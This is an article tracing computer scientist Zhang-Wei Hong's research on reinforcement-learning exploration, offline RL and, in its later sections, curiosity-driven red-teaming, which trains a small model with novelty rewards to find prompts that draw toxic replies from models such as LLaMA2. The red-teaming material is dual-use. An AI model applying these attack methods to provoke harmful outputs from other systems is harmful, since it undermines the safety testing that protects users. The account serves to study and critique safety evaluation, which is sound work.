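# Zhang-Wei Hong: a research career from National Tsing Hua University to MIT and the MIT-IBM lab

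## Education and early research in Taiwan, 2014 to 2020

Zhang-Wei Hong (洪章瑋) is a computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Hong earned two degrees at National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan and a PhD at MIT, then became a principal investigator at a laboratory that MIT and IBM run jointly, according to Hong's personal page. Hong's best-known work in AI safety is a 2024 paper on training one language model to find prompts that make another misbehave. The method builds on earlier work with games and robots on getting a learner to try new things.

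### Reinforcement learning in a small example

In a simple reinforcement learning (RL) problem, a robot starts in one corner of a large grid, moves one square at a time, and earns a point only when it reaches the opposite corner. It has no map. RL trains such a system by trial and error to collect more reward. The robot's state is the square it occupies, and its policy is the rule for choosing a move in each state. The policy is now usually a neural network that gives each possible move a probability. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected return, the sum $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$ of the rewards along the way, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

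At first the policy is nearly random, and a random walk on a big grid rarely ends in the far corner. The robot keeps scoring zero, which gives the training nothing to work with. Researchers call a reward like this sparse. Deceptive rewards can make things worse. If there are a few small rewards near the starting corner, a policy that collects them scores higher than anything else the robot has tried, so training settles on it and the robot never crosses the grid.

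The remedy in both cases is exploration, which means trying unfamiliar actions to find better ones than those already known. The crudest way to explore is to make some moves at random. Another is to give the robot a small reward, on top of the reward for the task, for entering squares it has rarely visited. This extra reward is called an intrinsic reward, or curiosity reward, because it depends on what is new to the robot.

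### National Tsing Hua University

According to Hong's CV, Hong studied for a bachelor's degree in computer science from 2014 to the end of 2017 and a master's from 2017 to the end of 2018. The university library dates the master's thesis, *Diversity-driven Exploration Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, to 2019 and lists it under Taiwan's academic year 107, which began in August 2018. Hong probably finished the work in 2018, and the library recorded the thesis in 2019. While still an undergraduate, Hong held short engineering jobs at the Industrial Technology Research Institute in late 2015 and at the chip maker MediaTek in the summer of 2016, then started as a research assistant at the university that October.

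Hong's first published paper came from the group of Min Sun, a computer vision researcher in the electrical engineering department. Researchers already knew that slight changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) found that game-playing systems trained by RL have the same weakness. They argued that the work mattered because nobody could trust such a system to drive a car without knowing how it can fail.

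Other researchers had just shown that disturbing what a game-playing system sees at every step ruins its play. Lin and colleagues noticed that most steps hardly matter. In Pong, for example, a wrong move has no effect while the ball is far from the paddle. In five Atari games, disturbing only the important steps, about a quarter of the total on average, did as much damage as disturbing all of them. They also tried to steer the system into a situation the attacker chose, up to 40 steps ahead, and succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. The other two games have several randomly moving enemies, which made the future harder to predict. The stronger of the two learning algorithms they tested was also harder to fool in every game but Pong. They took this as a hint that better players may be more robust, though a comparison of two algorithms is weak evidence.

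Hong worked mainly in Elsa Lab, named after the heroine of the film *Frozen* and led by Chun-Yi Lee, who supervised Hong's master's thesis. According to a biography from National Taiwan University, Lee had a Princeton doctorate and had worked as an engineer at Oracle before joining the computer science department at National Tsing Hua University in 2015 and founding the lab there. Lee wanted robots that could manage without expensive sensors. The university's 2018 release, *讓機器人在虛擬世界練功 清華創新 AI技術奪冠*, described a robot the students built, which weighed more than 80 kilograms and found its way with one cheap camera. Software turned the camera picture into flat patches of colour, red for people and blue for vehicles. Because a simulator can draw the same patches, the robot could practise in simulation and then use what it had learned on a real street, where it avoided obstacles and followed a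 walking person.

In March 2018 the team won the grand prize in NVIDIA's Jetson Developer Challenge, which drew 114 submissions, according to ChallengeRocket. Yu-Ming Chen, a teammate, most remembered the late nights tuning parameters with Hong until the robot finally moved. Lee's students had won an earlier NVIDIA contest in Taiwan, in 2017 according to Hong and in 2016 according to the university.

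### Diversity-driven exploration

Simulation makes attempts cheap. It does nothing to stop a learner from repeating the same useless attempt a million times, and that was the subject of Hong's thesis and of the conference paper with the same title, Hong, Shann and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity-Driven Exploration Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their idea was to push the policy away from its own recent past. Any RL algorithm of this family trains its network by minimising some loss $L$, a number that is high when the network does badly. Hong and colleagues replaced it with

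$$L_D = L - \mathbb{E}_{\pi' \in \Pi'}\left[\alpha\, D(\pi, \pi')\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the current policy, $\Pi'$ is a set of recent earlier policies, $D$ measures the distance between two policies, and $\alpha$ weights that distance. For $D$ they mostly used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when each move has the same probability under both policies and grows as the probabilities diverge. Training minimizes $L_D$, and the distance enters with a minus sign, so a policy that differs from its predecessors gets a lower loss.

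If the last few policies all went right along the top edge of the grid and found nothing, the ordinary loss provides no reward to learn from, but the distance term still favours a policy that goes down. The method needs only copies of old policies, or of the action values that determine them, whereas many curiosity rewards need a separate model to estimate which squares are new. Unlike random noise, the method changes the policy itself, so the robot can follow its new course consistently for a whole episode.

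The policy gets stuck if $\alpha$ is too small and favors novelty over the task if $\alpha$ is too large, so Hong and colleagues adjusted the weight after each training step. They multiplied it by 1.01 if the average distance was at or below a chosen threshold, and by 0.99 if it was above. If the distance stays at or below the threshold, the weight doubles in about 70 steps.

For A2C, an algorithm that learns only from fresh experience, the researchers compared the current policy with just the five most recent ones. This made training unstable, so they also weighted each old policy by its score. In the "proactive" version, the best of the five gets a weight of −1 and the worst +1, which draws the new policy towards the best and pushes it away from the worst. In the "reactive" version, the weights run from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst, so the new policy only avoids failures.

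The first tests compared versions of DQN, a standard algorithm for Atari games, on gridworlds much like the example above. With a single reward on the grid, the diversity-driven version reached an average reward of 1.0, the maximum, at every grid size. Plain DQN mostly followed the same route. A variant with random noise in its network explored more of the grid but kept revisiting squares, and it failed to find the reward on the larger grids. On grids with deceptive rewards, the diversity-driven version escaped the small rewards and found the large one.

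On Atari games, Hong and colleagues trained each learner for 40 million frames and repeated every run with three random seeds. In *Freeway*, where the only reward lies across a road, their learners found it quickly while the others stayed at the starting position. In *Venture*, the diversity-driven DQN was the only one to learn a successful policy, but adding the same idea to A2C brought no substantial gain. The method did no better than the baselines on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a platform game in which a player must do many things right before scoring at all. Other approaches succeeded on that game. For example, DeepMind (2020) reported that its Agent57 outperformed humans on the hardest Atari games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*.

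The third set of tests used MuJoCo, a physics simulator. A simulated humanoid trained in the ordinary way learned to earn reward by leaning forward, but it leaned so far that it soon fell. One trained with the diversity-driven method began the same way but later learned to walk. When Hong and colleagues rewarded a running robot only for getting past a set distance, theirs was the only method to learn a stable policy. In a reaching task with similarly sparse rewards, every method succeeded, but theirs learned faster.

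NIPS (now NeurIPS) accepted the paper in 2018 and published three reviews of it. One reviewer liked its originality and thought many practitioners might adopt the method because it is easy to add to existing algorithms. The same reviewer saw a possible problem with the adaptive weight $\alpha$, which would keep growing as a policy neared the best one, because the policy should then stop changing and the distance would shrink. Another reviewer wanted to reject the submission for ignoring a large body of earlier work using distances between policies, and complained of "un-principled tricks", but became more favorable after the authors' reply.

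The published version addresses the point about earlier work by citing methods that limit how much a new policy may differ from the old one and explaining that the diversity term does the opposite. The doubts about the baselines are harder to dismiss. Two reviewers noticed that one competing method, which adds noise to the network's parameters, did worse than the plain algorithm in the MuJoCo tests, although earlier papers had found the opposite. If that method was badly tuned, part of the reported advantage comes from the poor tuning. The gridworld results are more convincing because they show where each learner went.

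The 35-page thesis cites a 2017 paper on curiosity-driven exploration co-written by Pulkit Agrawal, who later supervised Hong's doctorate. The conference paper also used the curiosity method as a baseline in the Atari tests.

### Rewarding one model for another's failures

A second Elsa Lab project studied how a learner can find the experience from which another model can learn most, rather than how it can find reward. Hong, Fu and colleagues (2018) worked with inverse dynamics models in *Adversarial Active Exploration for Inverse Dynamics Model Learning*, which they presented at the Conference on Robot Learning in 2019. An inverse dynamics model takes a robot's present state and the state it should be in a moment later, and predicts the command that leads from one to the other. Training it requires a lot of data, and moving the robot's arm at random produces mostly uninformative data.

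So they trained two learners with opposing goals. An RL agent moves the arm, and the inverse model predicts the agent's action $a_t$ from the states before and after it. The agent's reward is the model's squared error, $r_t = \beta \lVert a_t - \hat{a}_t \rVert^2$, where $\hat{a}_t$ is the predicted action and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. The inverse model trains on the same data, so its errors shrink and the agent has to find other actions that the model still predicts poorly.

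With the original reward, the agent collects cases so hard that the inverse model's performance collapses after about 10,000 samples. Hong and colleagues therefore replaced the reward with $-|r_t - \delta|$, which is highest when the model's error, $r_t$, equals a fixed value $\delta$. With their default $\delta$ of 1.5, errors of 0 and 3 earn the same reward.

They tested the inverse models on simulated robot arms and a robot hand, by having each model reproduce a sequence of states from a successful expert run. The results varied a good deal with the task:

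- In a simple reaching task every method got a success rate of 1.0.
- In pushing an object, the adversarial method matched a model trained directly on expert demonstrations and beat the rest.
- In sliding an object across a slippery surface, all methods failed, the one with expert data included. Friction, which the model cannot observe, partly decides where the object ends up.
- With the robot hand, the adversarial method succeeded about 40% of the time against roughly 20% for the other automatic methods, but expert demonstrations did far better. The hand has many joints, and none of the automatic methods had brought it into more than a narrow range of poses.

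The baselines here also included Agrawal's curiosity method, which rewards an agent for outcomes that a world model predicts badly. In two of the arm tasks, it did worse than random actions. Hong and colleagues observed that the arm first stretched into many poses and then settled into one, which the world model soon predicted well, so the reward dwindled. They used a different RL algorithm from the original method, and the result applies only to data for inverse models.

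Two themes of Hong's later work on language models are visible in these papers. The thesis is about making a learner seek variety, and the attack paper is about finding the ways a trained model fails. In the 2019 work, an RL agent earns its reward from another model's mistakes, and curiosity-driven red-teaming, the 2024 method, has the same basic setup. But the 2019 work aimed only to produce a better robot controller, and its inverse model learned from each mistake as it went.

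### Darmstadt, Appier and Preferred Networks

From July to September 2018, Hong was a visiting researcher with Jan Peters at TU Darmstadt in Germany. Hong's CV lists a German-Taiwanese summer fellowship under 2019, but no other stay in Germany. From February to June 2019, Hong was an intern at Appier, a Taiwanese AI company. Hong's connection to the company was Min Sun, who had become its first chief AI scientist in July 2018 (Appier, 2018) and continued to teach at National Tsing Hua University (National Tsing Hua University, *Professor Sun Min of EE is the chief AI scientist of Appier*). Hong describes the job as an engineering internship in the CV and as a research internship, with Sun as adviser, on the personal page.

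Hong's next internship, at the Japanese company Preferred Networks from June to September 2019, led to a paper that again used policies that behave differently. In *Periodic Intra-Ensemble Knowledge Distillation for Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Nagarajan and Maeda (2020) trained three policies together on one task. The policies started with different random weights and so behaved differently. For each episode, the program picked one at random to act, and all three learned from the result. Every 5,000 steps, it took the policy with the best recent average performance and trained the other two to match its outputs, a technique called knowledge distillation.

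Hong and colleagues argued, from earlier work on distillation, that a network can learn new behaviour by copying the best of the three policies without losing behaviour it has already learned, so copying need not erase the differences that make three policies useful. On several MuJoCo tasks, their method learned from fewer attempts than soft actor-critic, a leading algorithm, did alone. That comparison somewhat favours their method, because they reported the best of the three policies at each checkpoint. The method also did better in a fairer comparison, against three policies that shared their experience but never copied one another.

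Hong returned to National Tsing Hua University to work as a full-time research assistant from October 2019 to March 2020. In September 2020, Hong moved to MIT to work with Agrawal.

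## Doctoral research at MIT on rewards and exploration

At MIT, Hong joined the Improbable AI Lab, which Pulkit Agrawal directs. The lab aims to build machines that learn about their environment automatically and continuously, according to MIT CSAIL Alliances' *Improbable AI Lab Lab Tour*. According to MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, Agrawal came to MIT after a PhD at Berkeley and co-founded SafelyYou, a company that uses computer vision to reduce falls among people with dementia.

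Agrawal had helped develop the curiosity method that Hong used as a baseline in Taiwan. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Deepak Pathak, Agrawal, Alexei Efros and Trevor Darrell rewarded a game-playing agent whenever a model failed to predict what would happen next. The agent got through two video games surprisingly well with no other reward, according to MIT Technology Review's *Curiosity may be vital for truly smart AI*. In *Mario Bros.* it learned to stay alive, because dying cut its exploration short. The method's weak point is the prediction model, because it was still unclear how such a model should handle several possible futures, as AIhub's *See, Hear, Explore* (2021) pointed out.

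Hong's doctoral thesis, *Generative Discovery via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), presented reinforcement learning (RL) as a tool for discovery that might find new compounds or better robot controllers by trial and error. Hong addressed three obstacles: extra rewards that mislead the learner, recorded data that consist mostly of poor attempts, and a lack of variety in the solutions RL finds.

### Novelty bonuses that help and hurt

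Most curiosity methods add a novelty bonus $r^I$ to the task reward $r^E$ with a weight $\lambda$ that the researcher fixes before training, so the agent collects $r^E + \lambda r^I$ at each step. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, showed how this goes wrong on a small map. The task reward is at the top, and a corridor along the bottom contains dots that change places in every episode. The dots always look new, so an agent with a fixed bonus weight can keep wandering in the corridor and never go up. In their test, this agent did worse than one with no curiosity bonus.

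The same thing happens in Atari games. The bonus helped a great deal on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where task rewards are rare, but on *James Bond* the agent did much better without it. Nobody knows in advance whether the bonus will help on a new task, and the best weight for it can change during training, since exploration is more useful before the agent has found any reward.

Chen and colleagues wanted the agent to be curious only as long as this cost it nothing on the task. Their algorithm, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), starts from this problem:

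$$\max_{\pi} J_{E+I}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_E(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_E(\pi')$$

$J_E$ is the expected return from the task reward alone, and $J_{E+I}$ is the return with the bonus included. The constraint allows only policies that achieve the highest possible task return. Since that maximum is unknown, EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone as a baseline. The main policy learns from the reward $(1+\alpha)r^E + r^I$, where $\alpha$ is never negative. The algorithm raises $\alpha$ to give the task reward more weight when the main policy earns less task reward than the baseline, and lowers it to give the bonus more relative weight when the main policy earns more.

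Suppose the corridor offers a bonus of 1.5 and no task reward, while the way up offers a task reward of 1 and a bonus of 0.2. With $\alpha = 0$, the corridor is worth 1.5 and the way up 1.2. Once the yardstick policy has found the way up, the curious policy earns less task reward than the yardstick policy, and $\alpha$ starts to rise. When $\alpha$ exceeds 0.3, the way up is worth more than the corridor, even though the bonus remains.

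Training two policies could double the amount of play needed, so EIPO lets one policy play at a time and trains both on the result. This works only if the two behave similarly, and the algorithm therefore limits how much it learns from actions on which they differ strongly. As a result, the constraint is approximate in practice.

The researchers tested EIPO on 61 Atari games. Their bonus was random network distillation (RND), which measures novelty by how badly one network predicts the output of another, random one. They estimated the probability that a run of one method outscores a run of another on the same game, averaged over the games. RND with a fixed weight was about even with no bonus, at 0.49. The probability was 0.65 for EIPO against no bonus, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.67, and 0.59 for EIPO against a bonus that fades on a fixed schedule. EIPO also did better than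 a fixed weight on a handful of games where the researchers tuned that weight separately for each game, which suggests that changing the weight during training matters.

At a probability of 0.65, the agent without a bonus still matches or beats EIPO in about a third of comparisons. EIPO's gain also seems to come mostly from games where curiosity does harm. On the games where RND helps, EIPO averaged 436 on a scale based on the plain agent's scores, compared with 427 for RND with a fixed weight, and the confidence intervals ran from about 100 to over 850. When Chen and colleagues replaced RND with the 2017 curiosity reward, the improvement was less consistent. They could not tell whether RND was the better bonus or EIPO's settings needed adjusting for each bonus.

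Chen and colleagues wanted a method that people could apply to a new task without tuning it first, rather than aiming for record scores. In MIT News' *Ensuring AI works with the right dose of curiosity*, Hong said that problems that used to take a week could now give satisfactory results in a few hours.

Hong shared first authorship with Eric Chen, a recent MIT graduate whom Hong advised. Chen had tried rules of thumb for balancing the two rewards, which suggested using a constraint. Hong formulated the constraint and built the first prototype. Joni Pajarinen of Aalto University gave feedback on the theory and became a regular co-author. Pajarinen also led research at TU Darmstadt, where Hong had visited in 2018.

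### Hints written by people

Pathak, the first author of the 2017 paper, did not work on EIPO but told MIT News that it would be interesting to see how such methods scale from games to real robots. Hong's next work on the problem used simulated robots and a different kind of extra reward. Engineers often add hints to a robot's reward, such as points for moving a hand closer to a door handle. These hints can also mislead. A humanoid robot that earns points for walking like a person may never discover a faster gait that looks nothing like walking.

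An older remedy is to design the hint so that it leaves the best possible policy unchanged. But such a guarantee is little help if training never gets near the best policy. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, which NeurIPS had accepted in 2024, asked for something more modest. Their algorithm, Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization (HEPO), maximizes the task return $J$ plus the return from hints $H$, on condition that

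$$J(\pi) \geq J(\pi_H)$$

where $\pi_H$ is a policy trained on the hints alone. The weight on the task reward rises and falls much as in EIPO. The main difference is the yardstick. EIPO compares the curious policy with one that sees only the task reward, and on a hard robot task such a policy may learn almost nothing, so beating it proves little. Both HEPO policies also play in every round, half of the attempts each, which removes EIPO's complicated rule for switching between them.

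On 29 simulated robot tasks with hints written by experts, HEPO had a 62% chance of doing better than training on the hints alone. EIPO did better than training on the task reward alone, but did not beat training on the hints alone. When Lee and colleagues gave HEPO EIPO's yardstick, its performance dropped, sometimes below that of training on the hints alone. So EIPO, the 2022 algorithm, did not carry over well to the robot tasks, at least partly because of its yardstick.

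They also asked twelve graduate students, with varying experience of robotics and machine learning, to write hints for a robot arm opening a cabinet. Half of the students used HEPO while refining their hints and half used an ordinary algorithm, PPO, so that the hints would not all suit one method. Two of the final versions had a sign error that rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. HEPO did significantly better than PPO with nine of the twelve students' hints. On a scale where 1 is what PPO achieves with the expert hints, HEPO's typical score was 0.94 and PPO's was 0.44. The difference is striking, but it comes from a single task.

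In the thesis abstract, Hong describes a framework that ensures training with hints finds better solutions instead of doing harm. The experiments support a weaker claim, with a 62% chance of improvement, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that HEPO is not guaranteed to reach the best policy. They add that the memory needed for two policies may discourage people from using it with large language models.

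Chi-Chang Lee, a master's student at National Taiwan University, led the project jointly with Hong. Lee and colleagues mention an extension of EIPO that balances imitating a teacher against earning reward. Idan Shenfeld, another of Agrawal's students, had published such a method with Hong in 2023. Srinath Mahankali, an MIT undergraduate, led a 2024 paper with Hong on another approach to exploration, *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In 2025, Hong and others published ORSO, which selects among reward functions during training, according to ML Anthology's list of Hong's papers.

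Researchers still use curiosity rewards. In OIST's *Success rate of robots with and without curiosity* (2026), robots with a curiosity reward learned to follow instructions such as "push left magenta dumbbell" significantly faster than robots without one.

### Learning from poor recordings

All of these methods need a learner that can keep trying things, which is expensive with a real robot and dangerous with a patient. Offline RL instead learns from a fixed set of recorded attempts. If an offline learner wrongly estimates that an action missing from the recordings would earn a high reward, it cannot correct the error by trying the action. Most offline algorithms therefore penalize a policy for straying from the recorded behaviour. This is sensible when the recordings are good, but it ties the policy to bad behaviour when most of them are bad.

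Hong spent June to August 2022 as a remote intern at Microsoft Research Montreal, where Rémi Tachet des Combes and Romain Laroche worked at the time. The three of them and Agrawal then published Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*. Their remedy was to leave the learning algorithm alone and change how often it sees each recording. They first scale the returns so that the worst recording has 0 and the best has 1. Recording $i$, with scaled return $G_i$, then gets the weight

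$$w_i = \frac{e^{G_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{G_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the weighting favors the good recordings. A very low temperature puts nearly all the weight on the best recording, and a very high one weights all recordings almost equally.

A dataset might contain 100 recordings of equal length of a robot on a grid. Five reach the goal and have a return of 1; the other 95 fail and have a return of 0. At one fork, the successful robots all went down and the rest went right. A learner that copies the data will go down 5% of the time. With $T = 0.2$, one of the values that Hong and colleagues used, each success weighs $e^5 \approx 148$ times as much as a failure. The five successes then make up about 89% of the weighted data, so the learner goes down 89% of the time. With $T = 0.1$, their other value, it would go down 99.9% of the time. The weighting adds no new data, but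 it keeps an algorithm that stays close to the data close to the successes.

This works only if a high return is a sign of good decisions. Tachet des Combes supplied a counterexample with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.6, and the other is a coin flip that gives 1 or 0, for an average of 0.5. If the learner sees only recordings with a return above 0.8, it sees only lucky coin flips and learns the worse action. Exponential weighting has the same problem. With equal numbers of both actions and $T = 0.1$, about 96% of the weight goes to the coin flip.

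A lucky starting position causes similar trouble. Hong and colleagues therefore proposed a second version, advantage weighting, which subtracts the return expected at the recording's starting point. To test both versions, they mixed recordings of simulated robots acting at random with a small share from a skilled policy. The table gives some results for behaviour cloning, which just copies recorded actions. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 1 matches the expert. Each cell shows the score with equal weights, followed by the score with advantage weighting.

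| Simulated robot | 1% expert recordings | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d (two legs) | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.01 → 1.03 | 0.03 → 1.08 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.04 → 0.17 | 0.04 → 0.97 | 0.05 → 1.03 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.02 → 0.02 | 0.02 → 0.14 | 0.02 → 0.68 |

With 5% expert data, the weights turned a useless policy into an expert one for some robots, but not all. With 1%, they helped little. The weights also improved three offline algorithms that were more sophisticated. They still helped in simple control tasks where one action in ten was replaced at random, so randomness is not always as harmful as in the coin example.

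Laroche devised a measure of how much a dataset could gain from reweighting. It is the average squared amount by which returns exceed the mean, with below-average returns counted as zero. If a share $p$ of the recordings has a return of 1 and the rest have 0, this equals $p(1-p)^2$. The measure is zero when all the recordings have the same return, and in this example it is highest when a third are good. Among datasets with similar average returns, those with higher values gained more from reweighting. On 30 standard datasets without the artificial mixing, reweighting did about as well as the alternatives. Hong and colleagues noted that such extreme mixtures are uncommon in the standard collection, so the method's practical value depends on how often real recordings are mixed this way.

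A few months later, *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (Hong, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) addressed a weakness of weighting whole recordings. A mediocre driver who starts close to the destination gets a high return, and a good driver's recording may stop before the end of the trip. Advantage weighting is meant to correct for lucky starts, but it estimates the expected return from the same incomplete recordings and had only limited success in the new tests.

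The new method trains a neural network to weight each recorded step separately. Training favours weights that raise the average reward but penalises weights that describe behaviour no policy could produce. Roughly, the weight on steps leading into a state has to match the weight on steps leading out of it, so the network cannot give more weight to the last step into the goal without also giving more to the steps that led there. A second penalty keeps the weights from concentrating on a few rare steps.

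Hong and colleagues tested this on 72 datasets. On the 32 in which the recordings started from similar positions, the learned weights alone did not beat advantage weighting. On another 32 with varied starts, the learned weights beat every alternative, and using advantage weighting to initialize the network helped further. On the remaining eight, which had only 50,000 steps each, the learned weights did clearly better than advantage weighting with one of the three offline algorithms and about as well with the other two. The researchers had no theoretical guarantee for the method, and all the tests used simulated robots.

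A separate paper, *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2023), confirmed that a standard offline algorithm does worse as good recordings become rarer. It also warns about a related technique, which replays the steps that the learner predicts worst. Changing how often each step appears also changes the behaviour the data seem to represent, and an offline learner cannot collect new experience to correct for this. Hong's methods make that change deliberately to favour higher returns, but the coin example shows that they can still have this problem.

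### Diversity and the Qualcomm fellowship

The thesis's third problem is diversity, the need for many different good solutions instead of a single best one. Hong studied it through curiosity-driven red-teaming (CRT) of language models. In 2024, Hong and Shenfeld won a Qualcomm Innovation Fellowship for their project "Scalable and Automatic Large Language Models Safety Pipeline". They were one of 16 winning teams in North America, according to Qualcomm's *2024 North America Program Details*.

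## From exploration to red-teaming language models

Before releasing a language model, developers usually ask people to write prompts that might draw out harmful replies, and then train the model not to give those replies. This is slow, so in 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues trained a second language model to write the prompts. They used reinforcement learning to reward this red-team model whenever the target model gave a toxic reply. The red-team model tended to find a few prompts that worked and repeat them, so it missed many of the target's weaknesses.

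In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) treated this as an exploration problem, much like that of the robot that keeps collecting small rewards near its starting corner. Their method, curiosity-driven red-teaming (CRT), rewards the red-team model for trying new prompts as well as for eliciting toxic replies.

### How the project began

Hong's CV lists a research internship at the MIT-IBM lab from June to September 2023. Two of the paper's eight authors, Aldo Pareja and Akash Srivastava, worked there, and ICLR accepted the paper for its 2024 conference. Judging from the dates, the project probably began during the internship. Srivastava also collaborated with Hong outside red-teaming, as a co-author of Hong's 2023 paper on weighting individual recorded steps.

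According to the paper's statement of contributions, Hong led the project, programmed the method, ran the main experiments and led the writing. Idan Shenfeld set up an efficient way to fine-tune the models. Tsun-Hsuan Wang built and ran two of the comparison methods. Yung-Sung Chuang made a website for a small test with human participants, and James Glass advised on the test. Pareja prepared the computing cluster for the experiments on Meta's LLaMA2, Srivastava managed the computing resources, and Agrawal supervised the project.

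### The reward for a new prompt

In each round, the red-team model receives a short text $z$, such as a few sample instructions, and writes a test prompt $x$. The target model answers with a reply $y$. Training adjusts the red-team model $\pi$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y) - \beta D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|z)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|z)\big) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x|z) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)\Big]$$

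The first term, $R(y)$, is the probability that the reply is toxic, as estimated by a classifier for hate speech.

The second term keeps the prompts close to natural language by penalizing the red-team model for drifting from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a copy of the model from before the training. Without this penalty, the model could learn to write nonsense that produces high scores. For tests with instructions, Hong and colleagues added a separate penalty for gibberish.

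The third term, the entropy bonus, is large when the model gave a low probability to the prompt it wrote, so it encourages the model to spread its choices over many prompts. But a model can be unpredictable without finding anything new, for example by picking at random from ten old prompts.

The novelty rewards $B_i$ therefore compare each prompt with those the model wrote earlier in training. One reward falls as the prompt shares more words and short phrases with earlier ones. The other falls as the prompt's average similarity in meaning to earlier ones rises. To measure this, a network turns sentences into vectors, which point in similar directions when the sentences have similar meanings. Like CRT, Hong's 2018 method pushed a learner to differ from its past, but it compared policies rather than their outputs.

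The table shows three prompts with invented scores. It gives both novelty rewards a weight of 1, as in the paper, and omits the much smaller second and third terms. Each total is the reply's toxicity minus the two similarities.

| Prompt | Toxicity of reply | Overlap in words | Similarity in meaning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old and very effective | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| New and fairly effective | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
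| New and harmless | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 |

If toxicity were the only reward, the old prompt would score highest, and training would make the model repeat it. With the novelty rewards added, the old prompt scores lowest and the second prompt scores highest. When the model repeats the second prompt, however, the word overlap rises to 1 and the total drops to −0.6, so the model has to find a different prompt. The harmless prompt also outscores the old effective one, so CRT has a familiar problem: too large a novelty bonus can favor prompts that are new but ineffective.

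### Tests against other automated methods

The red-team model was the smallest version of GPT-2, with 137 million parameters. Hong and colleagues compared CRT with four baselines: the RL method of Perez and colleagues, a variant that rewards diverse replies instead of diverse prompts, and GPT-2 without RL, prompted with and without examples of successful attacks. They ran each method with three random seeds in the main tests.

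In the first test, the red-team model added a few words to the opening of a film review, and another GPT-2 continued the text. CRT drew about as many toxic replies as the other RL methods, but its prompts were more varied. In the second test, the red-team model wrote instructions for two models trained to follow instructions, including the seven-billion-parameter Dolly. CRT drew more toxic replies than the baselines, again with more varied prompts. Hong and colleagues suggested that better exploration helps more in this test because effective instructions are harder to find.

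They also tested whether simpler changes would work as well. A stronger penalty for leaving natural language made the prompts more varied but less effective. Sampling more randomly helped somewhat but fell well short of CRT. The entropy bonus alone did not increase the variety of wording, which supports the idea that a learner needs a memory of what it has tried.

One weakness of these comparisons is that CRT, unlike the baselines, is trained on two novelty rewards that are nearly the same as the two measures of diversity. Counting distinct prompts avoids some of this problem, although two prompts that differ by a single word count as distinct. Against GPT-3.5, CRT found about 50,000 different prompts whose replies scored above 0.9 for toxicity, while four runs of plain RL found 11, 39, 69 and 8,395.

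### The 196 prompts

The best-known result concerns LLaMA2-7b-chat, which Meta had trained with human feedback to avoid toxic replies. Meta had reported a toxicity rate of 0% for the model on a standard set of prompts. Using the same toxicity classifier as Meta, Hong and colleagues found 196 prompts that drew toxic replies. Live Science reported on these prompts in *Scientists create 'toxic AI' that is rewarded for thinking up the worst*.

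The published examples are much milder than that suggests. In one, which the classifier rated 94% likely to be toxic, LLaMA2 tells the user that becoming a doctor is not realistic for a language model. In another, rated 51%, it denies that college football is a real activity. A reply that dogs cannot have litters was rated 67%. Most of the replies are just wrong, though a few could offend if taken literally, such as one claiming that a Chinese cook has no personal life.

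This is partly because the researchers told LLaMA2 to explain why whenever a question made no sense. The small GPT-2 often wrote muddled questions, LLaMA2 replied that they were incoherent, and the classifier seems to have misclassified some of these clumsy objections as insults. The examples are only a selection, so some of the other replies may be worse. But the figure of 196 is a count of high classifier scores, and the paper doesn't show how many of the replies a person would call toxic.

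Hong and colleagues knew that a red-team model might learn to exploit its classifier. To check for this, they compared the classifier's scores for Dolly's replies with those of two other classifiers and found correlations of 0.92 and 0.95. They also asked GPT-4 to judge 3,000 replies per method. As the results table is labelled, GPT-4 agreed with only about 53% of the toxic ratings, but the precision and recall printed beside the table do not fit those labels. If the labels are reversed, the agreement was about 87%. Neither figure establishes whether the red-team model exploited the classifier in the LLaMA2 experiments, because the check used a different target model and a different main classifier.

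This is a general problem for automated red-teaming. In the OpenAI paper *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues warned that a red-team model can earn its reward by finding weaknesses in the grader instead of the target.

### The comparison with human testers

MIT CSAIL announced that the technique had "outperformed human testers", but the main text of the paper compares only automated methods. The claim seems to rest on a pilot study in the appendix, in which 16 people (the authors and their colleagues) each spent five minutes trying to provoke LLaMA2. None of their 100 prompts drew a reply that scored above 0.5.

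This is weak evidence that CRT is better than people. If the researchers generated 40,000 prompts against LLaMA2, as in their other main tests with instructions, about one in 200 succeeded. A hundred prompts with that success rate would all fail about 60% of the time. The participants were also not professional testers, and people trying to provoke a toxic reply are unlikely to write the kind of confused question that worked for GPT-2. CRT's clear advantage is that it can produce tens of thousands of prompts without anyone writing them.

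### The weights and the fading reward

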